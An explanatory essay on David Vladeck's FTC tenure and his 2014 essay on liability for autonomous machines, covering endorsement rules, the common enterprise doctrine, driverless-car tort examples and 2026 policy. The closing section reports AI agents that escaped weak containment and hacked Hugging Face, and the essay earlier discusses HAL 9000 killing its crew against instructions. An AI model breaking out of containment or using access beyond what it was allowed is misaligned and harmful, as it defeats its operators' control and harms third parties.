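In October 2009 the commissioners voted unanimously to revise the Endorsement Guides, which explain how the law on deception applies to testimonials and reviews. Under the guides, anyone who endorses a product must disclose a connection to the seller that readers wouldn't expect and that might affect how much they trust the review. In one of the new examples, a manufacturer sends a free console to a student who blogs about video games. If he reviews it, he should tell his readers where he got it. The guides are not binding rules, so the FTC would still have to prove deception in each case.

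Critics called this overreach. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, asked the FTC to withdraw the guides because they treated bloggers more harshly than newspapers, whose critics have long received free books and tickets without saying so in each review. The FTC answered that newspaper readers already understand how reviewing works, and that it meant to pursue advertisers more than individual bloggers. In an early case that fit this priority, the FTC settled in 2010 with Reverb Communications, a public relations firm whose employees had reviewed clients' games online while posing as ordinary customers.

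The commission had proposed the changes in 2008, so Vladeck inherited this project too. At the June 2009 conference, a moderator had asked whether the draft was paternalistic and quoted *Edenfield v. Fane*, the case Vladeck won for the Florida accountant, for the principle that speakers and audiences should judge the value of information for themselves. Vladeck's position was more consistent than this challenge suggests, because Florida had banned a kind of speech, while the guides ask a speaker to add a fact that helps the audience judge.

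### Common enterprise

The FTC often faces groups of small companies that share owners and move money among themselves. If it could collect only from the company that ran the deceptive advertisement, the owners could keep almost no money in that company. Under the common enterprise doctrine, each company in a closely linked group is liable for the group's wrongdoing.

Courts look at whether the companies are under common control, share offices and officers, mix their funds, and advertise as one business. They use these factors to decide whether the companies were separate in practice or only on paper, and no single factor is decisive.

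Suppose one family owns three companies that sell a worthless diet pill. The first runs the advertisements and has $50,000 in the bank, the second takes customers' payments and has $700,000, and the third ships the pills and has $400,000. The companies share an office and a bookkeeper, who moves cash among them as needed. A court finds the advertisements deceptive and enters one judgment for $900,000.

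If only the advertising company were liable, the FTC would recover $50,000. As a common enterprise, the three are jointly and severally liable, so each owes the full $900,000. The FTC can collect from them in any combination up to that total, such as everything the first two have and $150,000 from the third. If the shipper were instead an independent warehouse with its own owners, accounts and other customers, it would probably fall outside the enterprise, and the FTC could collect at most $750,000 from the other two.

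The example usually cited from Vladeck's years is the Ninth Circuit's *Fed. Trade Comm'n v. Network Serv. Depot Inc* (2010). The defendants sold internet kiosks as a business opportunity, but the venture was a Ponzi scheme that paid earlier buyers with money from new ones. The court upheld the finding of a common enterprise because the companies pooled staff and funds, were owned and managed by the same married couple, and all took part in selling the kiosks. In a 2015 case involving 22 companies, the Ninth Circuit cited the decision to support giving weight to shared offices, interrelated activity and mixed funds.

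Vladeck had little connection to the kiosk case. The FTC had sued in April 2005, and its general counsel's office handled the appeal, as *Brief of Plaintiff–Appellee Federal Trade Commission* (2009) shows.

The common enterprise doctrine is still good law, but it brings in less money than it did. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the provision the agency had relied on for most of its consumer refunds allows injunctions but not monetary awards. The Ninth Circuit later agreed, in an opinion available on FindLaw, that a group of companies was a common enterprise and liable for each other's acts, but it threw out the money judgment because of *AMG*. Vladeck defended the FTC's power to recover money in articles in 2016 and 2021, both listed in his Georgetown Law curriculum vitae. In the 2014 essay, he had adapted the doctrine for autonomous machines.

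## What his writing shows: the 2014 essay on machines without principals

In *Machines Without Principals*, Vladeck (2014) writes that he had "been asked to address" liability rules for machines such as driverless cars in the Washington Law Review's symposium on artificial intelligence. He doesn't say who asked him or why.

Vladeck writes in a footnote that the essay "draws significantly" on Ugo Pagallo's *The Law of Robots* (2013), a book on the technical, philosophical and legal questions that autonomous machines raise. He credits the idea that a machine could be a legal person to his Georgetown colleague Lawrence Solum, who raised it in 1992. He also admits that he is no engineer. After listing the radar, lasers and cameras on Google's test cars, he mentions other devices "far beyond my comprehension".

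Vladeck's Georgetown Law CV, whose latest dated entry is from 2022, lists no other title on AI. The closest later title is a 2016 article on consumer protection and big data. He testified on liability again in May 2020, but at a Senate hearing about COVID-19.

### When a machine stops being an agent

Vladeck starts with the machines of his day, such as surgical robots and autopilots. People design them, program them and can override them, so the law treats them as tools. Patients have sued over injuries from surgical robots, but none claimed the robot itself was liable.

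A fully autonomous machine would act on information it gathers for itself, in situations its makers may not have foreseen. Vladeck's example is HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills four astronauts. An employer generally isn't liable for what an employee does outside the job, and Vladeck suggests that HAL likewise stopped being anyone's agent when it turned on the crew against its instructions. HAL's makers would be liable under ordinary law if a programming error caused the killings, but it is unclear who would be liable if HAL had learned the behavior.

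His argument requires only that a machine's programming does not determine in advance what it will do in every situation. It doesn't depend on machines becoming conscious or deliberately breaking rules.

### Mrs. Arnold and the driverless car

Vladeck thinks most accidents would not raise this problem, and he explains why with *Arnold v. Reuther*, a 1957 Louisiana appeals court case. Mrs. Arnold hurried into Canal Street in New Orleans without looking, and Mr. Reuther hit her while turning left. She admitted she had been careless but argued that he had the last clear chance to avoid her. The court sided with Reuther because a human being "is not a mechanical robot" and needs a moment to react.

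Vladeck then imagines Mr. Reuther in a driverless car. A court would probably compare that car with other driverless cars and with its maker's specifications, which is a higher standard than that of a reasonable human driver. Whether Mrs. Arnold would win depends on how the car's figures compare with those benchmarks.

Suppose the industry standard is that a car should avoid anything it detects 12 feet away. This car's sensors could detect Mrs. Arnold at 15 feet, but the car hits her anyway. She would probably win under either of the courts' tests for design defects. Under one, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, and consumers would expect the car to meet the industry standard. Under the other, the risk-utility test, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost, and the rest of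 the industry has already shown that one would.

If the numbers were reversed, so that the standard was stopping within 15 feet and the car detected her only at 12, most driverless cars would have hit her too. Jurors who have heard that these cars will end accidents might still expect better, but a judge might overturn a verdict in her favor. Under the risk-utility test, she would have to prove that stopping within 12 feet was feasible and worth the cost. She would need an engineer and probably an economist to testify, and the carmaker would hire its own experts. The example assumes that she stepped out late. She would have a better case if the car detected her late because its sensors were poor.

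A plaintiff would have a much easier case if a part were broken. She would win, for example, if a radar sensor failed to meet the manufacturer's specifications and this contributed to the crash. Vladeck concludes that products liability law can handle driverless cars without much change as long as someone can trace the failure to a person or company.

### Accidents nobody can explain

Vladeck concedes that existing law may turn out to cover every accident. Courts can already deal with many unexplained failures through *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer fault or a defect from the accident. His example is Toyota, which received about 60,000 complaints of cars accelerating on their own. Engineers never isolated the cause, but an Oklahoma jury still awarded $3 million, and Toyota moved to settle some 400 injury cases.

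That inference is easier to draw when a failure recurs. As an example of a one-off failure, Vladeck returns to Mrs. Arnold, who again runs in front of a driverless car. Its programmers have made avoiding people its highest priority. It could swerve into a brick wall, which its designers expect the passengers to survive, or brake hard and risk a collision with the car behind. Instead, it brakes gently and hits her. Every part worked, and jurors might even think this was a sensible response. She would struggle to prove that a better design existed, so she would probably recover nothing.

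The example has two weaknesses. In a footnote, Vladeck quotes the standard definition of a manufacturing defect: a departure from the product's intended design, however careful the maker was. A car that fails to follow its main instruction arguably fits that definition, but he rules out a manufacturing defect claim because the mechanical parts worked. Mrs. Arnold also caused the danger herself, while his proposal is meant for people injured "through no fault of their own", so a pedestrian on the sidewalk would have suited his argument better. He doesn't say whether her carelessness would reduce her award.

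He wants courts to impose strict liability in these cases. Victims would not have to prove a defect, as they do in ordinary products liability. Courts often justify strict liability by the danger of an activity such as blasting. Vladeck can't use that argument, since he expects driverless cars to be safer than the cars they replace.

He gives four other reasons. It is unfair to leave a blameless person with the loss because nobody can find the cause. The makers can absorb the cost or spread it through their prices. A company that sold 500,000 cars and expected ten such accidents at $1 million each, for instance, would need to add $20 to the price of each car. Strict liability would save both sides the cost of arguing over fault that nobody can establish. Finally, a predictable rule may encourage innovation more than an uncertain one because companies can plan around it.

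Vladeck's "first law of litigation" is that the cost of litigating over products rises exponentially as they become more complex. He cites no study for this. It seems to come from his decades of litigation, although he doesn't mention his own cases. He also suggests that Toyota may have settled because trying each case would have cost more, but acknowledges that the company had not said so.

Vladeck distinguishes his proposal from no-fault schemes, in which mandatory insurance replaces access to the courts. He objects to them on the practical ground that no-fault car insurance had not worked as its supporters envisioned. His insistence on a system "implemented by the courts" is also consistent with his preemption articles, which defended injured patients' right to sue. This connection is an inference, since the essay does not discuss preemption.

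*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) describes the proposal as essentially an insurance system run by courts, close to Vladeck's own phrase, "court-compelled insurance". Other scholars doubt that strict liability would help. Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, calls "strict" products liability a "zombie regime" that does not free courts from deciding who is to blame. He would adapt *res ipsa loquitur* to robots within negligence law.

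### Who shares the bill

Under existing law, the carmaker would probably pay the whole judgment. It could not recover anything from a supplier without evidence that the supplier's part was defective, and in these cases there is none. Vladeck thinks this may be unfair when another company made the sensors or wrote the code. It could also weaken suppliers' incentive to improve their products.

Vladeck's solution is to alter the common enterprise doctrine, which the FTC uses to hold closely linked companies liable for the group's wrongdoing. Under his version, the companies would not have to operate as one business, as long as they shared the goal of building a driverless car. Liability would also no longer require wrongdoing. He acknowledges that this is a "substantial deviation" from the doctrine.

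Suppose a court awards $600,000 for an inexplicable crash. The carmaker, the sensor manufacturer and the software company have separate owners, offices and accounts, so the FTC could not treat them as a common enterprise. Under Vladeck's version, the victim could collect the full $600,000 from any of them. He doesn't explain how the companies would then divide it. With no fault to measure, a court might split it equally or by each company's share of the car's value, or the companies might settle it in their supply contracts. If the other two went bankrupt, a small sensor company could have to pay the entire award.

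The borrowed doctrine is the clearest trace of his time in government. He notes that the FTC "often invokes" it, and he twice cites the internet kiosk case decided during his term. He takes his definition from *FTC v. Tax Club*, which a New York federal court decided in January 2014, about two months before the essay came out. He does not say he got the idea at the agency, and his author's note identifies him only as a Georgetown professor. Still, the doctrine is not an obvious choice for someone writing about car accidents, and a former director of the bureau that brings such cases would know it well.

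Vladeck distinguishes his idea from enterprise liability, a theory that makes separate companies in the same hazardous industry pay when nobody can tell whose product caused the harm. The term is now used more broadly. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, proposes that courts ask what kind of risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. In his view, financial advice from an AI system fails this test because nobody can insure against a market crash. Isolated car accidents look much more insurable, which supports Vladeck's case.

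His alternative is to make the car a legal person, as the law does with corporations, so that the victim could sue it. State law would require the car to hold its own insurance policy, perhaps paid for jointly by the manufacturer, suppliers and buyer. A "kill switch" would disable the car if the policy lapsed. Vladeck likes that owners would contribute, although elsewhere in the essay he says it seems unfair to make them bear the liability.

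*How to Count AIs* (2026) contains a similar proposal for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Each would belong to a limited-liability entity called an "A-corp", whose human owners would normally risk only what they had invested. Vladeck's car would need enough insurance to cover any likely claim, so its victims would depend more on insurers than on how much its owner had invested. The tort scholar Gregory Keating, in an article from the USC Gould School of Law, discusses an English model in which self-driving cars carry their own insurance, but he has noticed insurers retreating from AI-related coverage.

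### The Brookings objection

Brookings' *Setting the standard of liability for self-driving cars* (2025) repeats Vladeck's four reasons and then challenges the claim that litigation costs would fall. His faculty page lists the article, but its only statements from him are quotations from the 2014 essay.

The objection is that nobody knows at the start of a case whether an accident is inexplicable. The parties would have to investigate the car, hire experts and rule out every defect before a court could apply Vladeck's rule, so they would still fight the expensive lawsuit he wanted to avoid. Brookings concludes that strict liability can save money only if it replaces the ordinary rules for all driverless car accidents.

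The objection overstates the problem for some victims. If a defect caused the crash, the carmaker pays, and if nobody can explain the crash, the companies pay together. A court could compensate the victim and leave the companies to argue about the cause. The objection is much stronger for accidents that have an explanation but involve no defect, as when Mrs. Arnold steps out 12 feet in front of a car that needs 15 feet to stop. She would probably lose under ordinary law, so her lawyer would call the accident inexplicable. The carmaker would answer with sensor data, and both sides would need experts again.

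The essay does suggest a reply. Vladeck writes that courts could treat the accident itself as proof of a defect, "even if there is compelling evidence that cuts against a defect theory". The carmaker's data would then no longer matter, and little about the cause would be left to litigate. He concedes in a footnote that current law does not go this far. It allows the inference only for failures that ordinarily result from a defect, and a bizarre one-off failure probably doesn't qualify.

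Brookings responds that this burdens manufacturers too much. A carmaker would have to pay even if it could prove that its car had driven as well as a competent person, and its liability costs would be "prohibitively high". The article gives no figures to support that prediction. But Vladeck's argument that costs would be modest depends on inexplicable accidents being rare, and it fails if courts infer a defect after every crash. He has to choose between a narrow rule that requires litigation to apply and a broad one that costs manufacturers more. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) warns against the broad kind, strict liability for all AI harms.

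Brookings prefers a standard from the law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman, under which the manufacturer would pay whenever its car failed to avoid an accident that a competent, attentive human driver would have avoided. Judges and juries already know how to decide such questions, and a victim would not have to find the fault in the software. If a car drove into wet cement, the manufacturer could not defend itself by showing that every other driverless car would have done the same.

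But the human standard would do little for Mrs. Arnold. Mr. Reuther won in 1957 because no human could have stopped in time, so the maker of a driverless car would also win, even if a rival's car could have stopped. Brookings would also let her bring an ordinary products liability claim, but acknowledges that such claims are hard to win. Its standard is easier to apply than Vladeck's but would leave more injured people without compensation.

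### Driverless cars and AI agents in 2026

Congress had not adopted any of these approaches by mid-2026. In February a House panel advanced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would set federal safety standards and preempt state laws on autonomous vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). The vote was 12 to 11, and Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, one of the bill's sponsors, withdrew her support and voted no. According to a PolicyRisk summary, complying with the federal rules would not erase liability under judge-made common law. That would preserve the kind of lawsuit Vladeck had defended for drugs.

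The BUILD America 250 Act, a separate bill on driverless trucks and other commercial vehicles, had broader support. It passed the House Transportation Committee 62 to 2 in May and was awaiting a floor vote (Office of Congressman Vince Fong, *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee*, 2026). Under the bill, the manufacturer would normally take on a human driver's duties while the vehicle drives itself (Sidley, *The BUILD America 250 Act*). This resembles the Brookings approach, but the bill would also leave existing strict liability rules unchanged. Different House committees and federal agencies handle trucking operations and vehicle safety, so Congress could settle the rules for trucks before those for cars (Holland & Knight, 2026). In July the Trump administration was also developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road (Claims Journal,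 *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026).

Courts continue to apply ordinary tort law. In 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system and ordered it to pay $243 million. Autopilot requires an attentive human driver, so the case did not test Vladeck's proposal. Ramakrishnan argues that common-law torts will also largely govern the development of the most advanced AI models until regulation is stronger, and offers a qualified defense of negligence.

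The FTC, Vladeck's former agency, rejects the idea that an AI agent can act for no one. In September 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that existing consumer protection and products liability law should come first, and that describing agents in human terms can help companies escape responsibility for what their tools do. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* connects this position to an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face after the company had failed to contain them properly. The FTC has since opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR. Vladeck's reasoning in the essay would probably also make OpenAI responsible for the Hugging Face incident, because the poor containment can be traced to the company.

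Hacking law is harder to apply. Paul Ohm, another Georgetown law professor, told a Senate subcommittee that the main federal statute covers only people who access a computer intentionally, which may not describe a company whose agent broke in without instructions. In October a House Democrat proposed draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.
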